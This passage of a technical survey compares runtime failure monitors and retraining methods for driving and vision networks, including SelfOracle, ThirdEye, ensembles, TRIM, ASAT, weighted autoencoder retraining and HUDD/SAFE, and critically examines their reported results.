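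ThirdEye scores each map by its average brightness, its average change since the previous frame, or the error of an autoencoder that reconstructs it. It then takes the maximum or mean score over a short window of frames and compares it with a gamma threshold, as in SelfOracle.

The test covered 349 failures. About two thirds came from "mutants", driving networks with deliberate training faults such as wrong labels, and the rest came from bad weather. ThirdEye caught 99 percent of the failures on average when it used the maximum change between maps in each window, compared with 86 percent for SelfOracle. When it used the mean instead, it caught only 67 percent. Averaging removes isolated false spikes, but it can also remove the brief spike that precedes a real failure.

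### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

A more direct way to measure a network's uncertainty is to obtain several predictions for the same image and see how much they differ. One method, Monte Carlo dropout, needs only a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the neurons at each step, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally disable it after training. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and proceed as follows:

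1. Run the image through the network S times, with different neurons switched off each time.
2. Average the S steering angles to get the prediction.
3. Compute the variance of the S angles and use it as the uncertainty.

A deep ensemble replaces the S passes with N separate networks. They have the same design and training images, but each starts from different random weights. The prediction is again the average of the N angles, and the uncertainty is their variance.

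Suppose five networks are given an image of a familiar bend and return 4.0, 4.2, 3.9, 4.1 and 3.8 degrees. The average is 4.0 and the variance is 0.02. On a snowy road the same networks might return 4, −6, 10, 1 and −9 degrees, with an average of 0 and a variance of 46.8. Training pushed all five towards the same answers on familiar scenes but did not constrain their answers on snow. The method can fail when the networks share a mistake, for example because they were all trained on the same mislabelled images.

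*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared both methods with SelfOracle and ThirdEye on 265 failures from the same Udacity simulator. The car drove at a constant 30 miles per hour. Earlier work had found that a three-second warning was enough to avoid a failure at that speed. The table averages the results over severe weather, milder weather and mutants. F3 combines precision P and recall R as 10PR/(9P + R), which gives missed failures much more weight than false alarms.

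| Monitor | Failures caught 1 s before (%) | Failures caught 3 s before (%) | Average precision, 1–3 s (%) | Average F3, 1–3 s (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 100 | 84 | 78 | 90 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 100 | 88 | 79 | 92 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 | 84 | 96 | 94 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 passes | 98 | 83 | 37 | 76 |
| SelfOracle | 94 | 64 | 60 | 75 |
| ThirdEye | 93 | 82 | 24 | 66 |

The ensembles were clearly best, and small ones were also the fastest. On a desktop processor, an ensemble of five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image, and one of 50 took 17.7. SelfOracle took 12.8 milliseconds, and Monte Carlo dropout with 32 passes took 13.6. ThirdEye was about 100 times slower than the ensembles. However, the steering network takes up only 4.7 megabytes, and running five copies of a large object detector would require much more computing resources.

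In severe weather, the ensembles of five and ten networks had a precision of about 42 percent, so more than half of their alarms were false. Only the ensemble of 50 reached 100 percent there. The abstract therefore overstates the performance of small ensembles when it says that ensembles detect most failures without any false alarms, even with relatively few networks. Grewal and colleagues also reported each method's results at the threshold that worked best on these failures, but developers cannot choose a threshold this way before deployment.

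SelfOracle beat ThirdEye in this comparison, although it had clearly lost two years earlier on largely the same simulations. The ranking evidently reversed because Grewal and colleagues matched the windows to each recording's actual frame rate, where the earlier study had used a fixed 15 frames, and gave SelfOracle a stricter threshold.

The mutant results also need some caution because the uncertainty scores came from newly trained networks applied to recordings of earlier drives. The ensemble apparently did not include the faulty network that was steering, and its members may have disagreed because a drifting car produces unusual camera views. Their disagreement is still a useful signal, but it is different from detecting the fault inside the driving network.

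### Predicting collisions in a complete driving system

*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) covers a broader task than keeping to the lane on a simulated track. It monitors Apollo, a full driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, in highway and urban traffic simulated with CARLA. Apollo has separate modules that detect obstacles, predict their movements, plan a path and control the car. Small errors can build up from one module to the next and cause a collision even when no single image or module looks abnormal. The monitor therefore reads the messages that the modules exchange over recent frames and estimates the risk of a collision within a fixed number of seconds. Unlike SelfOracle, it learns from recorded collisions.

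With the false-alarm rate set at 5 percent of frames, the monitor's recall was 37.8 and 29.8 percentage points higher than the best competitor's in the two settings. The median warning came 4.2 and 2.8 seconds before the collision, and each prediction took 2.49 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Cheng and colleagues also used the monitor's mistakes to choose further simulations for its training. This improved its F1 score on dangerous situations it had previously missed by up to 13.2 points more than other ways of choosing simulations did. All the evidence comes from simulation, where it is easy to produce more collisions.

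### From false-alarm rates to alarms per minute

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent of frames is a problem for a car that brakes at every alarm. With a camera running at 30 frames a second, the monitor would raise 108 false alarms an hour.

One remedy is to raise an alarm only after two suspicious frames in a row. If errors in successive frames were independent, the chance of two consecutive false positives would be 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. At 1,800 frames a minute, that would be about one false alarm every nine hours.

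Successive frames are nearly identical, though, so a shadow that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably cause another in the next. Suppose that after a false alarm the next frame has a 90 percent chance of being a false alarm too. The same 1.8 false frames a minute then arrive in runs that average ten frames, and a run begins about every 5.6 minutes. The two-frame rule removes only the runs that last a single frame, which leaves one alarm about every 6.2 minutes. Requiring ten frames in a row would stretch the interval to about 14 minutes but delay every genuine warning by roughly a third of a second.

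Averaging scores runs into the same limit. If each frame's score has variance σ² and any two scores have correlation ρ, the average of n scores has variance

σ² [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

Averaging ten independent frames reduces the variance to a tenth of its original value. With ρ = 0.9, averaging ten frames leaves 91 percent of the variance, and adding more frames cannot bring it below 90 percent. SelfOracle's results are consistent with correlated frames. Its 5 percent threshold came from single-frame errors, so averaging many independent frames should have pushed the false-alarm rate far below 5 percent. The rate stayed at 4.6 percent in sunshine, although differences between the training and test laps may have contributed.

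ThirdEye and the uncertainty study instead fitted their thresholds to whole windows. With one-second windows, a threshold that flags 5 percent of normal windows produces three false alarms a minute. The ensembles in the table used a threshold meant to flag 0.1 percent of windows in sunny driving, or about one false alarm every 17 minutes. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether false alarms were counted on sunny or on altered laps, so its precision figures cannot be converted into a measured number of alarms per hour.

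### Why missed objects are hard to monitor

When an object detector labels a pedestrian as a bicycle, it still returns a box, so the monitor can check the class scores or compare the features inside the box with those of training examples. If the detector misses the pedestrian, the monitor has no box, scores or features to check. Because an empty output is also correct for an empty road, the monitor has to infer from the rest of the image, or from the detector's hidden layers, that an object is missing.

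A detector can also miss objects in frames where it gives others high scores. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested a simple rule that flags a frame as unreliable when the detector's highest score is low. The rule's AUROC was 0.436, worse than guessing, probably because detectors miss more objects in crowded scenes, where they also find at least one object with high confidence.

Earlier monitors were trained to predict the detector's mAP on each frame, but a frame can have a high mAP even though the detector missed someone. *LFA* (2026) therefore trains its monitor for camera-based detectors on labels that mark a frame as an error if the detector missed any object in it. TRIM and the monitor described after it use similar all-or-nothing labels.

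### TRIM: activation statistics over time

TRIM monitors CenterPoint, a detector that finds objects in three dimensions from lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. It uses the activations of the detector's hidden layers and leaves the detector unchanged. Each layer produces many channels, which are grids of numbers covering the area around the car. TRIM reduces each channel to its mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. The best version uses two layers with 384 channels in total, which gives 1,920 numbers per frame. A small network takes the numbers for the current frame and the previous three and estimates the probability that the detector has missed something.

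A frame counts as an error if the detector misses at least one road user in a corridor that extends 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to each side. An object is missed if there is no detection of a matching class within three metres of it. The data came from nuScenes, a collection of 20-second driving scenes labelled twice a second. The monitor was trained on 560 scenes, and the final test used 150 others with 6,019 frames, of which 918 were errors.

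Scoring frames by their distance to the nearest error-free training frames, similar to the scores used for unfamiliar images, gave an AUROC of 0.617. A trained monitor that saw only the current frame reached 0.686, and a four-frame version reached 0.704. To catch 95 percent of the errors, the single-frame monitor had to flag 81.8 percent of the good frames and the four-frame monitor 75.9 percent. The improvement is small. At that setting, the four-frame monitor would flag about 4,740 of the 6,019 test frames, and only 18 percent of the flagged frames would be errors, compared with 15 percent if frames were flagged at random.

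In a separate test with three layers, using two frames instead of one raised AUROC from 0.679 to 0.694, but using eight added only another 0.003, even though the frames were half a second apart, much further than in ordinary video. The extra frames helped more when the monitor had to catch nearly every error. At 95 percent recall, the false-alarm rate was 82.6 percent with one frame and 77.4 percent with eight.

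Yatbaz and colleagues also trained the monitor to predict errors 1.5 seconds ahead, and its AUROC was 0.687. Part of this performance may come from errors that persist, since the detector often still misses an object a second after first missing it.

The final network takes 0.159 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. This figure excludes running the detector, reading out its activations and computing the statistics, which takes up to another millisecond on a powerful graphics card. Speed is therefore not the main obstacle to using TRIM. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend it as one signal among several, because it raises too many false alarms to work alone.

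### Comparing a detector with a general-purpose vision network

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, obtained much better results on a different task. Their monitor predicts whether YOLOv8, a widely used camera-based detector, has missed a person. It reads the detector's internal features at three scales, for small, medium and large objects. It also runs the image through DINO, a general-purpose vision network that learned from images without labels. Two small trained networks convert these sources into lists of 64 numbers, a and b, and the monitor computes their cosine similarity:

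s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The value s is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Training raises s for images in which the detector found everyone and lowers s for images in which it missed someone. Two random lists of 64 numbers are nearly perpendicular, so an image that neither network represents well should produce a low s and a warning by default.

The data were COCO photographs, 64,115 for training and validation and 2,693 for the final test. An image counted as unsafe if any person in it had no sufficiently overlapping detection. Zimmermann and colleagues set the threshold to reject 5 percent of the safe images in the validation set, then measured what share of the people in accepted images the detector had found. Without a monitor, this share was 64.3 percent. Three standard methods for detecting unfamiliar images raised it to at most 65.5 percent,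 and the new monitor raised it to 84.5 percent.

The standard methods did little better than guessing at separating safe images from unsafe ones, with AUROCs between 52.5 and 54.3 percent. This supports Guérin and colleagues' argument for judging monitors by wrong predictions, since most of the missed people were in ordinary photographs. But the comparison is uneven, because the standard methods learned only from safe images, while the new monitor also saw labelled failures. A classifier with the same labels but only DINO's features reached 69.1 percent. When Zimmermann and colleagues kept the features from both networks but replaced the cosine similarity with an ordinary classifier, it reached 83.7 percent. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from combining labelled failures with features from both networks, and little of it from the cosine similarity.

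The monitor improves the figure by rejecting images, not by finding more people. It may do this partly by recognising crowds, where the detector is likely to miss at least one person. None of the baselines in the main comparison simply counts people, so the experiment does not show how much recognising crowds contributes.

The monitor helped much less on unfamiliar images. On six further sets, which included cartoons, sketches and bad weather, the detector found an average of 29.1 percent of people without the monitor and 34.2 percent in the images that the monitor accepted. In bad weather, the set most relevant to driving, the share rose from 66.1 to 71.4 percent, so the detector still missed more than a quarter of the people in accepted images. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of about 85 percent for both ordinary and new kinds of images, which its results contradict.

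Running DINO alongside the detector adds a second large network with 86 million parameters. Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure the delay this causes, but they expect it to be significant and suggest checking only every few frames. At 30 frames a second, checking every tenth frame would leave a third of a second between checks, during which a car at 30 miles per hour travels about 4.5 metres.

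## A monitor that asks for labels and is itself retrained

Most of the monitors described so far stay fixed once built. After the loop repairs the model, a fixed monitor may keep flagging inputs that the model has learned to handle. *Into the Unknown* (Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, 2021) describes a monitor that changes along with the network. When it raises a warning, it asks a person for the correct label. Depending on the answer, the monitor or the network may need an update. The paper's example is a household robot that has to learn the objects in a new home.

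### Measuring the distance to a class

The new monitor starts in the same way as Outside-the-Box, which the same three researchers had developed earlier. The developers run labelled images of each class through the network and record the activations of one hidden layer. Images of one class can look quite different (a handwritten 7 may or may not have a crossbar), so a clustering algorithm sorts the activations of each class into groups. Each group has a box around it, with centre c and a radius r_i in each dimension i.

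Outside-the-Box only checks whether a new image falls inside a box. Lukina and colleagues measure how far the image's activations p lie from the centre, relative to the size of the box:

d = max over i of |p_i − c_i| / r_i

For a group with centre (2, 5) and radius (1, 2), a new image at (3.5, 6) has a deviation of 1.5/1 = 1.5 in the first dimension and 1/2 = 0.5 in the second. The distance is the larger of the two, 1.5. The monitor starts with a threshold of 1 for every class, which corresponds to the edge of the box, so it warns about this image. If the predicted class has several groups, the monitor uses the distance to the nearest one. With a second group at centre (5, 6) and radius (2, 2), the distance would be 0.75 and the monitor would accept the prediction.

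The person who labels the image also sees the distance, which indicates how strongly the monitor doubts the prediction.

### What the label changes

If the label matches the network's prediction, the warning was a false alarm. The monitor does not adapt after every false alarm. It keeps track of its precision and adapts only when this falls below 0.9. It then moves the group centres to take account of the newly labelled images and raises the threshold t for the predicted class:

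new t = t + (d − t) · m / n

Here n is the number of labelled images of the class collected so far, and m is the number that the system requires before it learns a new class. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, m is 300, or 5 percent of the average number of training images per class. If the image in the example was a false alarm and n is 600, the threshold rises from 1 to 1 + 0.5 · 300/600 = 1.25, so the same image would still cause a warning. If n is 1,200, the threshold rises only to 1.125, so false alarms have less effect as labels accumulate. When n is smaller than m, the threshold rises past the value of the image that caused the false alarm. If n is 150, for example, it rises to 2.

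If the label differs from the prediction, the warning was correct and the system checks whether to retrain a copy of the network. It retrains the copy once it has m images of an unknown class, or when the copy's precision drops below 95 percent of the original network's. It replaces the end of the network with a new output layer that includes the new classes, then trains on both old and newly labelled images, which is a form of replay. Finally, it groups the activations of the new classes and gives each of them a threshold of 1.

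### Tests with half the classes missing

Lukina and colleagues tested this on five image datasets. For each, they trained a network on about half the classes and then fed it a stream of images from all of them. They limited the number of labels to 5 percent of the training set, or 10 percent for EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits. For comparison, they put other monitors into the same system, including Outside-the-Box and a softmax monitor that warned whenever the highest class probability was below 0.9. The table gives averages over five runs.

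| Dataset | Classes known at start | Labels allowed | Precision, adaptive monitor | Precision, Outside-the-Box | Precision, softmax | Accuracy, adapted network | Accuracy, network trained on all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 5 of 10 | 3,000 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 5 of 10 | 3,000 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 5 of 10 | 2,500 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
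| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 22 of 43 | 1,960 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| EMNIST (letters and digits) | 24 of 47 | 11,280 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The adaptive monitor had the highest precision on four datasets but the lowest of the three monitors on traffic signs. It requested many labels at the start and fewer as it learned, and it used the fewest labels on the same four datasets. The softmax monitor sometimes requested labels more often over time. Lukina and colleagues suspect this happened because the retrained network gave lower scores to classes it had learned from few examples. On EMNIST, requesting fewer labels meant that the adaptive monitor discovered at most 42 of the 47 classes, while the others discovered all of them.

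On traffic signs, the adapted network was almost as accurate as a network trained on every class. It never learned more than 37 of the 43 signs, so the missing ones must have made up only a small part of the test. On CIFAR-10, it was 25 points less accurate than the network trained on every class. On both datasets, the system started to learn a new class after about 50 labelled images. Traffic signs are probably easier to learn from so few examples than photographs of animals and vehicles, because signs are standardised.

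The adapted network may also have forgotten some of what the original network learned about its five CIFAR-10 classes, but the overall accuracy of 0.54 doesn't show whether it did. The original network scored 0.83 on those classes. If the adapted network kept that accuracy, it must have scored only about 0.25 on the five new classes. If it did better on the new classes, it must have lost accuracy on the old ones, either through forgetting or because it had more classes to confuse them with.

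Lukina and colleagues run the adapted network beside the original to help the monitor recognise which classes are no longer new, and do not intend it as a replacement. The accuracy figures therefore describe a network that supports the monitor, and a developer who wanted to put it into service would first have to test it against the deployed checkpoint. *Into the unknown* (Kueffner, Lukina and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the work, adds an offline procedure that retrains the network so that the monitor detects problems better, without reducing classification accuracy.

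New classes were also much more common in the experiments than they would be on a road. At the start, about half of all images belonged to an unknown class. If only 1 percent of images were unknown, a monitor's precision would fall from 0.81 to about 0.04. This calculation is somewhat too pessimistic, because the share of unknown images fell during the experiment as the network learned. Still, most of the labelling budget would be spent on images of known classes. Lukina and colleagues name rare new inputs as a subject for future work.

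They also assumed that a person answers immediately. Retraining the network took between 19 seconds and 6 minutes on a laptop processor, and rebuilding the monitor for CIFAR-10 took 41 minutes. A vehicle would have to postpone such updates until it was parked.

### Errors that never raise a warning

The system receives true labels only for predictions that trigger a warning, so it can calculate the monitor's precision but not its recall. Suppose a network makes 100 errors in 1,000 predictions. The monitor raises 100 warnings, of which 70 are correct, and misses 30 errors. After its thresholds rise, it raises 20 warnings, of which 18 are correct, and misses 82 errors. The system would record this as a success because precision has risen from 0.7 to 0.9, and it cannot measure the fall in recall from 0.7 to 0.18.

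False alarms raise a class's threshold, which makes warnings rarer, and no rule lowers it when the monitor misses an error. Average precision stayed below the target of 0.9 on all five datasets, so the condition for raising thresholds probably held for much of each run. The check on the retrained network also uses only images that raised a warning, so it misses errors on all other images. The published results don't include recall, although the datasets were fully labelled.

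People can close this gap by labelling a random sample of the images that the monitor accepts. Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, use this approach for a monitor of unfamiliar images. They label every flagged image and each accepted image with probability p. Every unfamiliar image found in the random sample then stands for 1/p such images. If c is the number of unfamiliar images that the monitor flagged and s is the number found in the sample, the estimated miss rate is

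(s / p) / (c + s / p)

Suppose the monitor flags 1,900 unfamiliar images, and people who check 20 percent of the accepted images find another 20. These 20 suggest that the monitor missed 100 images out of 2,000 unfamiliar ones, a miss rate of 5 percent. The check requires many extra labels, about 1,540 if the monitor accepted 7,700 images.

ASAT uses the labels to retrain a small network that scores how familiar an image is. It then sets the threshold so that the estimated miss rate plus a margin for statistical error stays below a limit, 5 percent in the main experiments. ASAT replaces the old scoring network only if the new one accepts clearly more of the familiar images. At first there are too few labels to set a safe threshold, so the system sends every image to a person.

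In the main tests, a network trained on CIFAR-10 received a stream of images, a fifth of which were unfamiliar ones from other datasets. The usual fixed threshold, set to accept 95 percent of familiar images, had very high miss rates. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) presents an earlier method that adapts the threshold but not the score. Both it and ASAT kept the miss rate below 5 percent while the kind of unfamiliar image stayed the same. When both started from the energy score, ASAT ended up accepting over 40 percent more of the familiar images, so it needed less human help.

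When Yamada and colleagues switched the unfamiliar images from photographs of places to CIFAR-100 after 50,000 images, ASAT at first missed more of them than the method with a fixed score, because its scoring network had specialised in the earlier type. It recovered as new labels arrived. The proof that the miss rate stays under the limit assumes no such change and applies to a more cautious variant than the one tested. Yamada and colleagues leave changes such as noise or lower resolution to future work, so their results are little evidence of how ASAT would perform in bad weather.

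### Retraining on false alarms without human labels

A camera on a car produces too many frames for people to check every warning. Stocco and Tonella (2021), in *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*, retrain a monitor without asking people for labels. Their monitor is the autoencoder from SelfOracle, which warns when it reconstructs the camera image poorly. It raised many false alarms even in sunshine because some ordinary parts of the track appeared too rarely in its training images. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input, so new training images need no labels, and the system only has to identify which images count as normal.

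Stocco and Tonella judge each warning by how well the car is driving. If the monitor warns while the car is driving well, the system treats the frame as a likely false alarm and uses it for retraining. They tried two measures of good driving: the driving network's uncertainty, calculated by Monte Carlo dropout with 128 passes per image, and the car's distance from the middle of the road. On the simulator's lake track, the limits for the best monitor were a reconstruction error of 318 and a distance of 1.5 metres. A frame with an error of 400 would count as a likely false alarm if the car was 0.4 metres from the middle. At 2 metres, it would count as a likely correct warning and go into a separate store. On sunny laps, where they treated every warning as false, the system recognised 92 percent of the false alarms using uncertainty and 91 percent using distance.

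They then compared two ways to retrain. The first, from their earlier work, rebalances the training set by dropping some of the frames that the autoencoder already rebuilds well and duplicating the likely false alarms. In one of their examples, it keeps half of 2,314 ordinary frames and includes 26 false alarms twice, for a total of 1,209 training images. If there are many false alarms, the duplicates make the training set larger and retraining slower.

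The second method, confidence-driven weighted retraining, duplicates nothing. It minimises a weighted sum of the reconstruction errors e_i:

w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w_N e_N

The weight w_i depends on how badly the autoencoder rebuilt image i before retraining. If the weights equal the old errors, an image with an error of 400 starts with 16 times the influence of one with an error of 100, compared with four times without weights. The retraining therefore concentrates on scenes that the monitor represents poorly.

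A monitor can forget too. While it learns the rare scenes, it may get worse at rebuilding the common ones and raise new false alarms there. Stocco and Tonella measured this on the set L of frames whose error was below the threshold before retraining. With e as the old error of a frame and e′ as the new one, their forgetting score is

F = average over L of |e − e′|

If three such frames have errors of 100, 200 and 300 before retraining and 130, 190 and 310 afterwards, the absolute changes are 30, 10 and 10, and F is about 17. Because the formula uses absolute values, it also counts improvements as forgetting. F also doesn't depend on the threshold. If the threshold is 318, an increase from 310 to 320 creates a new false alarm but adds less to F than a harmless increase from 100 to 200.

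### Fewer false alarms and fewer missed failures

Stocco and Tonella tested eight versions of the autoencoder on three tracks, varying the training loss and the length of the code each image is compressed into. They counted false alarms on new sunny laps, then tested whether the monitor could predict failures three seconds ahead in rain that grew heavier until the car left the road. The table gives averages over the tracks for the four versions trained on plain reconstruction error, with frames chosen by distance from the middle of the road.

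| Code length | Result | Before retraining | After rebalancing | After weighted retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | False alarms in sunshine | 156 | 67 | 60 |
| 2 | Failures missed in rain (%) | 34 | 33 | 28 |
| 2 | Forgetting score | – | 79 | 55 |
| 4 | False alarms in sunshine | 152 | 42 | 25 |
| 4 | Failures missed in rain (%) | 19 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | Forgetting score | – | 56 | 44 |
| 8 | False alarms in sunshine | 162 | 20 | 6 |
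| 8 | Failures missed in rain (%) | 17 | 7 | 5 |
| 8 | Forgetting score | – | 61 | 51 |
| 16 | False alarms in sunshine | 154 | 16 | 8 |
| 16 | Failures missed in rain (%) | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| 16 | Forgetting score | – | 48 | 41 |

Both methods removed most of the false alarms, and weighting was better than rebalancing at every code length. Weighting also caused less forgetting on average, but not on every track. In one lake test, its forgetting score was 57, compared with 42 for rebalancing.

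The shortest codes gave the least reliable results. With frames chosen by uncertainty, rebalancing increased the share of missed failures from 34 to 41 percent for a code of length 2. Weighted retraining with the distance measure lowered the average share of missed failures for that code length, but raised it from 64 to 72 percent on the jungle track. Rebalancing also increased false alarms in one case, from 91 to 114 on the mountain track. Stocco and Tonella conclude that a code of length 2, which the original SelfOracle autoencoder used, is too short to hold the meaningful differences between the images.

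The fall in missed failures is surprising because the monitor had learned to rebuild more scenes, which could have made it less sensitive. Training only on sunny images may have made it more specialised in sunshine, so that rain stood out more. Some of the improvement may also come from longer training, since the experiment did not include an autoencoder trained for the same extra time without weights or duplicates.

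### When a hazard becomes normal

The system chooses frames by treating good driving as evidence that a scene is normal. In light rain, however, the car may still keep to the middle of the road. The monitor warns, the system files the frames as false alarms, and retraining teaches the autoencoder to reconstruct rain. When the rain becomes heavy enough to push the car off the road, the monitor may reconstruct those images too well to warn. The uncertainty measure is also unreliable when the driving network is confident but wrong, because the system can then mistake a correct warning for a false alarm.

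Stocco and Tonella acknowledge this danger but report that it did not occur in their experiments, because the retrained monitors still caught most failures. However, the frames for retraining came only from sunny laps, and rain appeared only in the final test, so the selection rule could not have admitted rainy frames. The experiment shows that a monitor retrained on more sunny frames can still recognise rain, which is much easier than recognising it when rainy frames could have entered the retraining set. They also tested only one round of retraining, so the experiment could not reveal a gradual drift over many updates.

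Human labels do not fully settle the dispute over how to count a correct answer to an unfamiliar input. Suppose the monitor in Lukina and colleagues' system warns about a sign half covered in snow, but the network has read the sign correctly. The person confirms the class, and the monitor counts its warning as a false alarm and may raise the threshold. Yet one correct answer is little evidence that the network will read the next snowy sign correctly. Because the monitor learns from its warnings, the way it counts this answer also affects later warnings.

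One precaution would be to keep a fixed set of recorded failures and reject any new monitor that misses more of them than the old one. Stocco and Tonella list such regression tests among the challenges of adaptive monitoring, but they study only how to choose the data. They also suggest keeping an archive of older images, which would help the monitor keep recognizing earlier normal scenes but would not stop a hazardous scene from being counted as normal.

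### Later tests on larger driving systems

EvoEye, the collision monitor that Cheng and colleagues built for Baidu's Apollo, is retrained on its own errors. Because it runs in simulation, the developers know about every collision, including those the monitor missed. After each simulated drive, they compute the average gap between the predicted risk and what happened. They then generate more situations like those where the gap was large or varied strongly, and after every 20 simulations they retrain the monitor on all drives so far.

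After six hours of this, the monitor's recall on the ordinary test set rose from 48.9 to 56.4 percent on the highway and from 64.8 to 75.0 percent at an intersection, with the threshold set for a 5 percent false-alarm rate. Six hours of randomly chosen simulations lowered highway recall to 42.6 percent and raised intersection recall to 69.5 percent. Evidently, the choice of examples mattered, and more data did not always improve the monitor.

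Cheng and colleagues also applied the loop to an autoencoder modelled on SelfOracle, which read Apollo's internal messages instead of camera images. Its F1 score fell from 7.5 to 6.6 percent on the highway and rose from 27.2 to 28.7 percent at the intersection. They attribute this to the monitor's limited ability to learn from the new data. More specifically, it may be unable to learn from the newly discovered dangers because it trains only on frames without collisions. The large gains that Stocco and Tonella found may therefore depend on failures in conditions that look unusual to a camera, such as heavy rain.

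Measuring distance from familiar groups of activations is open to similar doubt. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested a fixed monitor of this kind on VAD, a network that plans a car's path. The monitor compressed the network's camera features, described the normal ones as a mixture of Gaussian clusters, and flagged images that fitted the clusters badly. Its AUROC was 0.500, the same as guessing. A monitor trained on labelled failures, using the network's planning features, predicted failures much better. But even then, high scores could be misleading. The driving command alone predicted wrong headings with an AUROC of 0.795, because these errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads.

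## Grouping failures by cause to choose retraining images: HUDD, SAFE and SEDE

A model's labelled failures are usually too few to retrain it on, and labelling every new recording would cost too much, so developers must choose which new images to label. One approach is to group the failures that seem to share a cause, then label only the new images that resemble one of these groups.

Researchers at the University of Luxembourg developed three methods of this kind between 2020 and 2022 with IEE, a company that makes sensors for car interiors. IEE's networks classify the driver's gaze direction or head position, detect closed eyes, or mark points on the face such as the corners of the mouth. The classifiers use AlexNet, a network design from 2012, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well current models would perform.

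### HUDD: grouping errors by what the network relied on

*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first method, HUDD. It starts by computing a heatmap for each test image that the network misclassified. The heatmap records how much each neuron contributed to the wrong answer.

The computation runs backwards from the output. The winning class score is the initial relevance, and each layer passes its relevance down to the layer below. If neuron i has activation a_i and a connection of weight w_ik to neuron k above it, its relevance is

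R_i = Σ_k [a_i w_ik / Σ_j a_j w_jk] R_k

where only positive weights count. Suppose a neuron with relevance 0.9 receives input from two neurons. The first has activation 2 and weight 0.5, so it contributes 1, and the second has activation 1 and weight 2, so it contributes 2. They receive relevances of 0.3 and 0.6.

HUDD compares errors by the Euclidean distance between their heatmaps. It starts with each error in its own cluster, then repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds the least variance. It chooses the number of clusters beyond which adding more barely makes them tighter. It does this for each layer of the network and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters.

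Clustering grouped the gaze network's 5,371 errors into 16 clusters, and engineers can look at a few images from each. In some clusters, the pupil was barely visible. In others, the gaze direction was close to the boundary between two of the eight gaze classes. One cluster contained eyes looking straight ahead, a direction the network had no class for. More training images cannot fix that, so the engineers would have to add a class.

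Next, the engineers collect or simulate a large set of new images, and HUDD decides which ones are worth labelling. The number it takes for cluster i is

U_i = s · T · (1 − A) · c_i / c

where T is the number of test images, A the network's accuracy on them, c_i the number of errors in the cluster, c the number of all errors, and s a budget factor that Fahmy and colleagues set to 0.3. Since T(1 − A) is simply c, the formula reduces to U_i = 0.3 c_i, so a cluster of 80 errors gets 24 new images. Each new image goes to the cluster that contains the most similar error, or to the next nearest if that cluster is full.

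After people label the selected images, HUDD randomly duplicates them until every cluster is as large as the largest, so a rare cause of failure influences the retraining as much as a common one. For the eye-closure network, this turned 160 images in 14 clusters into 336, or 24 per cluster.

The last step retrains the network from its existing weights on the original data together with the new set. Fahmy and colleagues keep the original data so that the network does not lose accuracy on images it already handles. In the earlier notation, they minimise the old loss O along with the new loss N. Using all the original data is practical here because the largest original training set has only about 61,000 images.

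They did not directly measure whether the precaution worked. The eye-closure network's errors fell from 506 to about 237 on 4,232 test images, but we can't tell from this net change how many images the old network classified correctly and the new one got wrong.

### SAFE: grouping errors by how they look

HUDD needs access to the network's internals, which a car maker may not have if it buys the network from a supplier. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) therefore replaces the heatmaps with features from a separate, publicly available network. Its method, SAFE, runs each misclassified image through VGG16, a classifier trained on the large photo collection ImageNet. This gives 512 numbers per image, which a standard statistical method compresses to 256.

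SAFE also uses a different clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions. An image is a core point if at least m images, counting itself, lie within a radius ε of it, where m and ε are settings. Core points within ε of each other belong to the same cluster. Other images join a cluster if they lie within ε of one of its core points, and the algorithm discards the rest as noise. In one example, ten errors that show an eye in an unusual position form a cluster if m is 10 or less, but are discarded as noise if m is higher.

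Such clusters can have any shape. A series of faces turning gradually from left to right could form one long cluster even though the faces at the ends look different. To choose new images, SAFE therefore measures each one's distance to the nearest core point and labels the closest images in each cluster.

This leaves out images that resemble none of the known failures. Attaoui and colleagues accept this because such images would not improve accuracy on their test set, which they assume represents real use. In a deployed car, an image far from every known cluster might show a new kind of failure, so developers would still need a monitor or a random sample to find it.

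SAFE needs much less time and memory than HUDD. For the gaze network, computing SAFE's features took about 3 minutes and 74 megabytes of memory, while computing HUDD's heatmaps took 65 minutes and about 79 gigabytes.

### How much the grouping adds to random selection

Both papers tested the same six networks. Four came from IEE's work and used simulated images. The other two used real photographs, one to recognise traffic signs and the other to detect whether a person wears glasses. As a baseline, the researchers labelled about as many new images chosen at random, duplicated them until the set was as large as HUDD's, and retrained the same way. Accuracies after retraining are averages over ten runs.

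| Network | Original training images | New images labelled, HUDD / SAFE | Accuracy before (%) | After random selection (%) | After HUDD (%) | After SAFE (%) |
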